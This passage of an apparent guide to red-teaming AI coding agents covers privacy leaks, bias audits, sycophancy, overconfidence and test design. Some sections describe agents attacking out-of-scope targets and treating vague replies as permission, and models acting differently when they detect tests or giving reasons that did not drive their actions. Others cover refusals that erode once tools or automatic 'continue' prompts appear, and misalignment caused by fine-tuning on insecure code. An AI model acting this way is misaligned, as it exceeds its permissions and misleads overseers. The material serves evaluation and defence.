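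There is little evidence on how often models disclose sensitive data. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) compared two releases of OLMo 7B, using 2,897 prompts. The newer release produced more disclosures of secret keys and phone numbers of the kind the paper classes as malicious, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer in this respect. But both models are small and their developer has since replaced them, so the result doesn't show how often a leading coding agent in late 2026 would reproduce a working key.

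The model may also have invented a string that looks like a key. Testers can search the training data or public repositories for an exact match, but trying the key on someone else's service would be unauthorised access. A company can run a safer test with its own cancelled keys. It gives the model the lines of code that came before a key in a public repository and calculates the probability that the model will produce the key. As a control, it calculates the same probability for random, unpublished keys in the same format. Whatever the result, the company should cancel any key that has been public, since people can find it without a language model.

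### Two accounts and planted records

A system can reveal data that its model never memorised. To check for this, testers create two user accounts and give each a record containing its own canary. They sign in to the first account and try to obtain the second account's record, both by asking for it and by making ordinary requests that might bring it up, such as asking for a summary of recent complaints. They also check that each user can retrieve their own record, because otherwise a system could pass the test only because its search is broken.

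The judge has to examine the logs as well as the replies. If the second user's canary reached the model during the first user's session, the search ignored the users' permissions, even if the model didn't repeat the canary. If the user was allowed to have the system read both records, the fault may be in what the model passed on. Repeating the test in a new session can reveal data that the system should have discarded but kept in memory.

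Testers should put a different canary in each place where data could escape, so they can tell which route a leak took. An exact search misses a canary that the model has rewritten, for example by turning a date of birth into an age. To catch these leaks, testers can also plant an unusual fact, such as a refund for 43 identical umbrellas, and have a judge look for any mention of it.

Credentials need their own canaries. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* explains that conventional scanners look for secrets in source code. They can miss a credential in an agent's written instructions, in an environment variable (a setting passed to a program when it starts) or in text that a program prints. An agent reads what its programs print, so one carelessly written diagnostic message can put a password in the model's input.

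### Data used for the wrong purpose

An agent may have permission to read a record and still send it to the wrong person. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient would expect to be seen by a physician but not by a bank's loan officer. Under contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its context. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five things that describe a flow: whom the data is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. Testers can change one of these and keep the other four the same. For instance, they might ask for the same refund history first to resolve a complaint and then to choose customers for an advertisement.

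These tests should include information that the agent has to pass on, because otherwise an agent could avoid leaks by sending nothing. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses 125 simulated workplace tasks, typically with four items to share and four to withhold. DeepSeek-R1 revealed a sensitive item in 15.8 per cent of tasks, the lowest share of the nine models, but it conveyed only 53 per cent of the necessary items. GPT-5 conveyed 93 per cent of the necessary items and revealed a sensitive one in 28 per cent of tasks. Grok-3 revealed a sensitive item in 51 per cent of tasks.

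Newer agents also leak confidential data when the tests are hard. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 936 tasks with made-up personal data in email, calendars and other applications. In one task, someone in human resources asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent using GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager a confidential background check. This table gives five of the 12 results.

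| Model and harness | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

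These rates don't measure how often agents leak data in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote instructions that made leaks more likely and kept only the tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had already leaked. That selection may also raise the rates for agents that resemble GPT-5.6 Sol. The tested agents received no privacy policy for the task, so the results don't show how well they would follow one. But the same model leaked more in one harness than in another, so a company should test the combination of model and harness it plans to use.

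The kind of data mattered even more. Averaged over the 12 agents, personal preferences leaked in 84.7 per cent of cases and booking details in 76.5 per cent, compared with 29.4 per cent for US social security numbers and 17.1 per cent for credit-card information. A team that plants only fake card numbers would therefore miss the most likely leaks.

*Capable but Careless* (2026) found that 12 of 15 computer-use agents leaked information in more than half of its scenarios. These scenarios were also found through a search that used other agents. The paper's countermeasures reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and raised usefulness by 16 to 23. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models that conveyed more of the necessary information also tended to reveal more sensitive information. The two findings are compatible, because a developer can improve a model on both measures even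 if existing models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

### Corrupted data

Data poisoning means altering the data that a model trains on or reads so that the model produces wrong results. Unlike indirect prompt injection, it does not require instructions in the data. For example, a false exchange rate can do damage when an agent uses it in a calculation.

To test an agent, the team runs the same task with clean data and with one altered record. It decides beforehand whether the agent should consult a more reliable source, report the conflict or stop. The team should focus on data that an attacker could change under its threat model. An agent that relies on the company's official ledger may be acting reasonably even when the ledger is wrong, and the company would do better to protect the ledger than to make the agent distrust it.

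Testing for poisoned training data is more expensive because the team has to train two copies of a model, one with the altered examples and one without. The team compares the copies on ordinary inputs and on inputs related to the alteration, since a poisoned model may behave normally until a particular subject comes up. A company that only buys access to a finished model can't run this comparison.

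### The payments agent's customer records

Suppose the invented payments company uses a model from an outside developer. If nobody has trained the model on the company's customer records, it can't have memorised them, and the red team can skip the memorisation tests for those records. The company should first confirm that the developer doesn't train on the agent's conversations. If it later decides to fine-tune a model on old tickets, it should set aside a random half of them before training. The team can then compare the tickets used in training with similar ones that weren't, which few outside researchers can do. It can also add canaries to the training data to measure exposure.

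The other tests cover the agent's working copy of the records, which the team fills with made-up customers, each with a distinctive card number, address and delivery note. The team then files a ticket as one customer and checks whether another customer's details appear in the agent's response or that session's logs. The agent may legitimately read many customers' records to find the cause of a fault, so for this test the team counts a failure only when details leave the agent's working area.

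In a hypothetical set of 200 runs, the agent leaks no card numbers but includes customers' delivery notes in 14 pull requests. A search for card numbers alone would miss these leaks. The logs show that the agent opened each record to reproduce a fault, then copied the record into the code as a test example. It had a good reason to read the notes, but not to show them to everyone with access to the code.

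For the corruption test, the team considers what an outsider can change. Customers can edit their own delivery notes but not their payment history. In one record, the team writes a note that an earlier refund never arrived, although the payment history shows that it did. Then, on a test copy of the service, the team asks the agent to correct any missing refunds. The agent fails if it issues a second refund without checking the payment history.

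## Testing how a model makes decisions

A model that keeps every customer record private can still make bad decisions. Some of its decisions are recommendations that a person can overrule, such as which applicant to interview, which patient to treat first or which bug to fix first. An agent also makes decisions and acts on them itself. When the payments agent works on a ticket, it chooses which files to change, whether to ask about anything unclear and when to stop. People may not notice a bad choice until it does damage.

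One wrong answer rarely shows a flaw in how a model decides. Suppose the invented payments company also uses its agent to review engineers' pull requests, and the agent rejects a good one. It may have misread the code, given an answer it wouldn't repeat, or been harsher because the author had a foreign name. The rejection looks the same in each case. Experienced engineers might also disagree about whether to accept the pull request. But testers can submit it repeatedly under different names. If changing the name reliably changes the verdict, the name is affecting the decision, whichever verdict is right.

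### Paired tests

A paired test uses two cases that differ only in one feature that should not affect the decision. Testers might change a name, the order of the options or the wording of the question. They give the model each case in a separate conversation and count the pairs in which the decision changes.

In a hypothetical test, the payments company submits each of 500 pull requests twice, once under name A and once under name B. The numbers in this table are invented.

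| | Approved under B | Rejected under B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved under A | 301 | 38 |
| Rejected under A | 14 | 147 |

The agent approves 339 pull requests under name A and 315 under name B, a gap of 24 in 500, or 4.8 percentage points. The 448 pairs with the same verdict both times contribute nothing to this gap. If the name made no difference, the 52 reversals would be equally likely to go either way and would split roughly 26 to 26. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. If *b* and *c* are the two kinds of reversal, the statistic is

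(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (38 − 14)² / (38 + 14) = 11.1

A value this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests (*p* < 0.001). Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, a slightly more cautious version of the test that gives 10.2 and a *p* of about 0.0014. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 7.6 points, so the name probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

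As with other counts of test results, the calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Testers who want to draw conclusions about a group need many names from it, because the agent might react to something peculiar to one name.

McNemar's test can miss an effect that favours each name on different pull requests. If 38 pull requests passed only under name A and another 38 only under name B, the statistic would be zero, although about 15 per cent of decisions had changed. To find out whether the names caused those changes, the team can submit each pull request twice under the same name. If only 4 per cent of decisions then change, the names are making the agent less consistent, even though neither has an overall advantage.

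### Hiring audits

In 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported a paired test of employers in Boston and Chicago. Fictitious résumés received 50 per cent more callbacks under distinctively White names than under distinctively Black ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job postings and decided whether to offer a telephone interview.

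GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, with 953 reversals in their favour and 443 against. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B), although two of these results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the later models also favoured women. A team that tested only for bias against Black applicants or women would have missed these gaps. The study is weak evidence of how older models behaved in general because it included only one model from 2023.

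Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear bias in either direction. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. The models rated the cases, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four cases at a time. About two of the 36 planned comparisons would fall below *p* < 0.05 by chance alone, so the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and none remained significant.

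Such a result is informative only if the test could have detected a bias. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. Their analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported a ranking penalty. With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran ruled out a penalty that large in hiring, but they couldn't rule one out in lending or triage.

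The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. Measured on the same scale, this was about twice the largest effect of any name group, though the difference could be due to chance. Testers should therefore rotate the order. They also need to keep their pairs complete, so that they compare the same applications under different names. In one part of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points, but only because the Black names in that subset appeared on weaker applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

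Bias can also enter before the decision. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly a million résumé summaries from four models. When the names changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mainly in the most extreme summaries. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation made the decisions less stable but didn't consistently favour one group. McNemar's test can miss this kind of effect.

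### Medical audits

Name and identity labels seem to have larger effects in some medical tests. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social or demographic description but not the clinical facts. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. More care isn't necessarily better, since an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient.

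The direction of the bias can vary between tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients but less pain medication for women. Averaging the two tasks could partly cancel out these biases. Effects can also depend on a combination of features. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) used 12 versions of each emergency case to cover every combination of two sexes and six racial categories.

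In medicine, it can be hard to decide which features are irrelevant. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested ten models on children's emergency cases and varied details such as how the child arrived and how crowded the department was. Arrival by ambulance may be a sign of severity, so a model that changes its decision because of it isn't necessarily wrong. The study found that neither larger models nor models trained on medical text were reliably less biased.

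### Artificial cases and real use

An audit with invented cases can show that a name affects a model's decision, but the effect may be larger or smaller in real use. A name can usually change only a close decision, so testers who choose many borderline cases will find more reversals than a company would see in its ordinary work, while those who choose obvious cases may find none.

The results of a bias test also depend on which cue signals a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The apparent bias could change in size or even direction. Models can also infer identity from dialect or from the prose of a résumé with the name removed, so hiding names doesn't necessarily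 remove the bias.

Audit conditions may also differ from those of the real system. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly used short prompts and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. They also had only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. They warn that their results don't certify any deployed system as fair.

The payments company could avoid some of these problems by testing with its own past pull requests, with the authors' names replaced, in the harness it uses every day. It should also compare actual approval rates for different groups of engineers. Those rates are harder to interpret because the engineers' work also differs, but they could reveal problems that swapping names doesn't, such as a tendency to reject a writing style common in one office.

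### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to yield to a user's wrong view or to tell users what they want to hear. In the usual test, a user asks the model a question, objects to its answer and asks again. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes this test and two others. The first is scored by how often a correct answer becomes a wrong one. The second counts how often a model agrees with opinions the user has stated. In the third, a judge model marks whether replies offer emotional validation, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's premise without question. A model that does well on one of these tests could do badly on another.

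Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, made the usual test a paired one by replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection. They then subtracted the share of answers that changed without the objection from the share that changed with it. For example, if a hypothetical model changes 30 per cent of its answers after an objection and 12 per cent when asked again without one, the objection accounts for 18 percentage points.

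The researchers tested 11 models in about 760,000 replays. On moral questions, the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its verdict rose by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 4.7 points when the user mildly challenged the answer without giving an opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score can lead a buyer to choose the wrong model.

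A changed answer can also be an improvement. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after an objection, and was much more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any new work, and after a user stated the opposite view, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Testers should include both correct and incorrect objections, because if every objection were incorrect, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

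Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* that models adopt a user's wrong answer much more often when it is hard to check. They gave eight models 200 questions and had the user push a particular answer for three turns. They left out conversations in which the model already agreed at the start, then counted how often it agreed at the end. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models adopted the user's wrong answer in 1.3 per cent of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7 per cent of those about logic puzzles that required combining many clues. The models endorsed the user's preference in 77.0 per cent of conversations about personal choices, but those questions had no correct answer, so agreement there isn't clearly a fault.

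When models gave in on a hard puzzle, it was usually one they couldn't solve. They gave in on 35.5 per cent of the hard puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5 per cent of those they could. At maximum reasoning effort, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna gave in on any hard puzzle.

A useful test for the payments agent would be to give it an engineer's confident but false claim that a retry can't pay anyone twice, and make the claim one that the agent can disprove only by reading several files. The team should run the test at the reasoning setting the company uses.

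### Overconfidence

A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its stated confidence implies. To measure this, testers ask for a probability with each answer, group answers with similar probabilities and check what share of each group is right. Suppose the payments agent judges whether 200 bugs are urgent, gives 90 per cent confidence each time and is right about 140 of them. Its accuracy is 70 per cent, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

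The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. For each answer, testers take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The agent in the example scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. If it had claimed to be 70 per cent sure each time, the same answers would have scored 0.21. But if an agent gives every answer the same probability, testers can't use it to decide which answers to check, so they should also test whether an agent is more confident when it is right.

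Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and they may change under pressure. In Huang and Zhang's test, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same moral verdict all 21 times on many questions. Even on those questions, it changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often when a user stated an opposing opinion than in the control. A company that lets an agent act alone whenever it is confident should check how accurate the agent is in those cases.

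### Asking and declining to answer

Models sometimes need to hold off on a decision, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether they recognise questions that they can't properly answer. A judge model counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts from the benchmark, of which 44.7 per cent were unanswerable. Some of these lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise, and others asked about things that nobody knows. Testers should report abstention rates separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, because a single average can hide that a model refuses too often.

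*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their answers still failed to identify the unsolvable ones. The eight newer models that Yang and colleagues tested were fairly resistant to a related pressure. When a user insisted on an exact figure for something nobody could know, the models accepted it in 8.0 per cent of conversations.

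When a request is unclear, asking a question can be better than declining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) scores a request for clarification as a proper response and a direct answer without any caveat as a failure. The payments company can turn this into a paired test, using two tickets in which an engineer asks the agent to delete old records but only the first specifies which ones. The agent should carry out the first request and ask about the second. The judge should check the database as well as the reply, because an agent could delete the records before asking its question.

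### Staying within the task

To test whether an agent stays within its task, the team lists the files, accounts and systems the task allows it to touch, then compares the list with the logs. The list should cover the project's own tests, since a coding agent might alter a test to make it pass. Tasks that the agent can't finish by permitted means are often the most revealing, because they give it a reason to go beyond what is allowed. The team should also run an easy version of each task to see whether the agent oversteps only when it gets stuck.

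In a September 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI ran the evaluation entirely in simulation and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity.

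Part of the problem was unclear instructions. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A company should therefore state an agent's limits explicitly, but it can't rely on the statement alone.

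In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82 per cent of runs. Each time, it received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked. A test that rewarded an agent just for asking would have rated Astra the more careful model.

OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's findings, because AISI looked for one kind of violation in scenarios designed to provoke it. But it means AISI's two rates shouldn't be used to rank the models on every kind of task.

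### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It might be more careful because the test resembles ones from its training, or less careful because no real person can get hurt. Souly and colleagues believe the second effect may explain some of Astra's attacks. The model often discussed whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes gave simulation as a reason for attacking. However, it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

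Hiring audits are particularly easy for models to recognise. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests had been for. When the four candidates differed only in their names, the models, answering in their own words, identified a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. They also ranked all such candidates as equal, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a bias.

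The way testers ask whether a model recognises a test can distort its answer. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised a fairness audit by varying the candidates' qualifications. When "fairness test" was one of the options offered, the models chose it for 70 per cent of the disguised audits, but also for about 74 per cent of control requests that contained no comparison between groups. When the models answered in their own words, they identified only 2 per cent of the disguised audits. Testers should use open questions to avoid suggesting an answer, and include controls to detect false positives.

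Making a simulation more realistic helps, but may not be enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a later AISI study of an Anthropic model, left Astra out of one comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for the researchers to trust its results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and lists awareness of evaluations among the reasons for caution. The payments company can at least replay real tickets in a copy of its own system and compare the agent's behaviour there with logs of its ordinary work. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test.

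### Stated reasons

A model asked to explain a decision can generate a plausible reason that had no influence on it. The same problem affects the reasoning that some models write before they act. In AISI's tests, Astra sometimes classified a target as out of scope and then attacked it anyway. It also claimed that a 64-character string had 63 characters, and took this as a sign that the environment was fake. Souly and colleagues think that Astra's claim that the environment was fake may sometimes have been a justification for the attack rather than its cause.

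Huang and Zhang found a simpler example. After a user disagreed with a correct answer, Haiku 4.5 wrote that it would recalculate, then gave a wrong answer without showing any calculation. A reader who saw only the statement about recalculating would think the model had checked its work.

Stated reasons are still useful as ideas for further experiments. Suppose the payments agent says it rejected a pull request under name B because the change had no tests. The team can add suitable tests and resubmit it under the same name. If the agent still rejects it, but approves the original version under name A, the missing tests probably weren't the reason for the rejection. The team would need to repeat this with other pull requests, since a single pair of results could be due to chance.

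## Turning general findings into software tests

Most research on how language models handle data and make decisions uses conversations or written answers. A company that relies on a coding agent needs to know whether faults found this way also appear when the model edits files and runs commands. They often do. More dangerously, a model can refuse a request in conversation but carry it out when it has the tools, so a good result in chat is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

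### Building the software version of a test

Suppose the model behind the invented payments agent gives way when a user insists on a wrong answer to a logic puzzle. The red team can turn this finding into a software test in five steps:

1. Restate the fault without its setting. "Accepts a wrong answer to a puzzle" becomes "accepts a confident false claim that it could have checked".
2. Find a software task in which the fault would do harm. This could be the case suggested earlier, in which an engineer wrongly assures the agent that a retry is safe, here while the agent reviews the pull request.
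3. Replace the text judge with a check on code or execution. The agent fails if it approves the change and one refund request then produces two payments on a test copy of the service.
4. Add a harmless control task. The engineer makes the same claim about a retry that really is safe. This exposes an agent that simply rejects everything.
5. Run both versions on the same model. The team puts the claim and the code to the model in an ordinary conversation, then gives the agent the same claim with a pull request.

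The fifth step should compare results case by case, because two equal failure rates can hide failures on completely different cases. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, use a measure called conditioned divergence, which in general terms is

(cases safe in conversation but unsafe with tools) / (cases safe in conversation)

In a hypothetical test, the model resists 150 of 200 false claims in conversation, but the agent approves the faulty change in 45 of those 150 cases, a divergence of 30 per cent. As in Huang and Zhang's test, the team should subtract the effect of asking again. If the model accepts the false claim in 15 of the 150 conversations when the team repeats them, asking again accounts for 10 percentage points and the new setting for about 20.

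Software tests should resemble ordinary work, because in ASTRA's tests of coding assistants, defences that stopped artificial attacks still failed on realistic requests.

### Harmful programming requests

Refusal is the easiest conversational behaviour to test in a software setting. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) sorted harmful programming requests into three categories with 26 subcategories. Copyright has 11 subcategories, including licence-key generators and watermarking, and malware has another 11, including ransomware and spyware. The third category, unfair or dangerous uses, covers biased code, cyberattacks, attacks on machine-learning models, and phishing.

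The researchers started from published work, tried prompts on a model and added related subcategories based on its replies. They discarded vague prompts and those with both harmful and harmless uses. The remaining 509 handwritten prompts include 165 on copyright, 155 on malware and 189 on unfair or dangerous uses.

They labelled each response as a refusal, harmless information, an answer with a warning, or a direct answer. They counted the last two as harmful because a user can ignore a warning. Three of the researchers labelled 1,000 responses and agreed almost perfectly. They then trained an automatic evaluator on these labels. It converts the prompt and response into numbers that represent their meaning, which a classifier uses to choose a label. On responses it hadn't trained on, its agreement with the human labels averaged 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The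 researchers had also tried language models as judges, but some refused to classify the harmful material.

The researchers tested 70 models with between 3 and 504 billion parameters, leaving out the most expensive ones. Google's Gemma 2 models rarely refused but usually gave harmless information, while several Hermes models often answered directly. Specialising in code didn't make models safer. In a ranking from fewest direct harmful answers to most, the three coding models came 20th, 49th and 62nd.

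Most models that outside developers had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) were more harmful than the originals. The makers of the Hermes models wanted them to follow instructions without refusing on moral grounds, and the makers of Dolphin removed refusals from the training data. Two Dolphin versions of Mistral's Mixtral models ranked 53rd and 57th, compared with 41st and 44th for Mistral's own versions. There were exceptions, such as a Dolphin version of Llama 3 that ranked eighth. But a company that fine-tunes a model, or buys a fine-tuned one, can't rely on safety results for the original.

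Larger models gave somewhat fewer direct harmful answers (the correlation with size was −0.27). This may be because companies that can afford to train very large models can also spend more on safety, rather than because of size itself. Models directly answered nearly half of the requests about remote-access malware, watermarking and attacks on machine-learning models. Remote-access software has many legitimate uses, which may have made those requests look less suspicious.

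Newer models have replaced the ones tested in *Code Red!*, so its rankings are of historical interest. It also measures willingness to help, so code that doesn't work gets the same score as code that does.

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, replaced the text judge with a series of checks. They asked coding agents for malicious programs and recorded whether each agent complied, whether the result was harmful, whether the code was free of syntax errors and whether it ran to completion. In an empty folder, agents complied with 61 per cent of requests on average, and 27 per cent of requests led to a harmful program that ran. When the folder held one unfinished malicious file, agents complied with 78 per cent of requests, but only 4 per cent of requests led to a harmful program that ran. The agents often had trouble editing the right part of the file.

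Which setting looks more dangerous therefore depends on the check. Even the last check is incomplete, because a program that runs without errors might still fail to do the harm its author intended. The setting also had a large effect on refusal. An agent using GPT-4.1 complied with 33 per cent of requests in the empty folder and 98 per cent when it had a file to finish. The tasks weren't identical, but the agent may have treated finishing a file as routine code completion.

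### The same request in chat and with tools

Saha and colleagues also sent the same explicit requests to seven models, both alone and inside a coding agent. The success rate was higher inside the agent for six of the seven, and the average rose from about 31 to 45 per cent. They report a 1.6-fold increase, which is the average of the seven models' individual ratios.

The agents' records suggest this happened because the harness automatically told the model to continue after it refused. The model then began to plan, often recasting the request as an educational demonstration. A fairer comparison would also press the model to continue in an ordinary conversation. GPT-4.1's rate instead fell from 34 to 15 per cent, partly because it asked for clarification and nobody was there to answer, so both results depend on the harness as well as the model.

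Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, broke the change from chatbot to agent into steps. They gave eight open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that supplies tools for each task. They kept each request the same but changed the surrounding instructions and tools. This table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

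| Model | Conversation | Agent-style instructions, no tools | Tools visible, but told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Across the eight models, refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from the first condition to the last. Agent-style instructions had little consistent effect on their own. Making the tools visible accounted for 23 to 62 per cent of the total drop, even though the model was told to reply in words. Models that refused almost equally often in conversation behaved very differently with tools, so refusal rates in the first condition did not predict those in the last.

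Rodríguez and colleagues could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests fairly well from the models' internal activity, so the models hadn't simply stopped recognising harmful ones. But with tools, a request had to register as more harmful before a model would refuse it. Refusals with tools were also easier to overcome. An automated attack altered requests that Llama 3.1 70B had refused both with tools and in conversation. It broke all the refusals with tools within 40 steps and none of those in conversation.

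The measurements differ between the settings, which may explain part of the gap. A judge model graded the conversations, while a program checked whether the tested model had called the relevant tools. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so a model that reasons before acting might do better.

Gupta and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 384 groups of matched harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. In chat, the models refused 44 to 76 per cent of the requests. When given tools and ordinary instructions, they made unsafe tool calls for 10 to 52 per cent of the requests they had each refused in chat. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt reduced the figure from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen3 14B.

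Command R 7B looked the safest, with the lowest divergence at 10 per cent, partly because it tended not to use tools at all. It used a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. In the harmless controls, it used tools on just 40 per cent of requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. The controls also tested the scoring rules, which flagged only 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of harmless runs.

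This experiment has limits too. The requests in the tool version named specific tools, so their wording may have contributed to the failures. The researchers also inspected each tool call without executing it and didn't test longer sequences of actions.

The problem also affects proprietary models. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12 per cent of the time in chat and 74 per cent when the model was controlling a browser. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call in the same run. A company can't estimate its agent's failure rate by applying a standard correction to the rate in chat, because the gap between the two varies too much between models and harnesses.

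### Training on insecure code

Training a model on faulty code can also make it behave badly in conversation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for help with Python, paired with insecure code as answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

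Betley and colleagues used two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, so further training on code wasn't enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material didn't have it either, even though the models still learned to write insecure code. This suggests that the apparent purpose of the insecure answers mattered.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions on each subject and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved badly far outside the subject it was trained on. The effect was stronger than with insecure code, and the researchers attribute the difference to how they generated the advice. Subtly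 wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives more recent rates for three models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data. On questions outside those subjects, 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of their responses, respectively, were misaligned. None of the models was trained on code, so the results support the general effect but don't show how strong it would be after training on insecure code.

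In a separate experiment, researchers used the insecure-code data to make a misaligned version of GPT-4.1. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences generated by this model could cause misalignment, even after they removed numbers with negative associations such as 666. A company that trains a model on another model's output therefore can't rule out this risk by reading the data.

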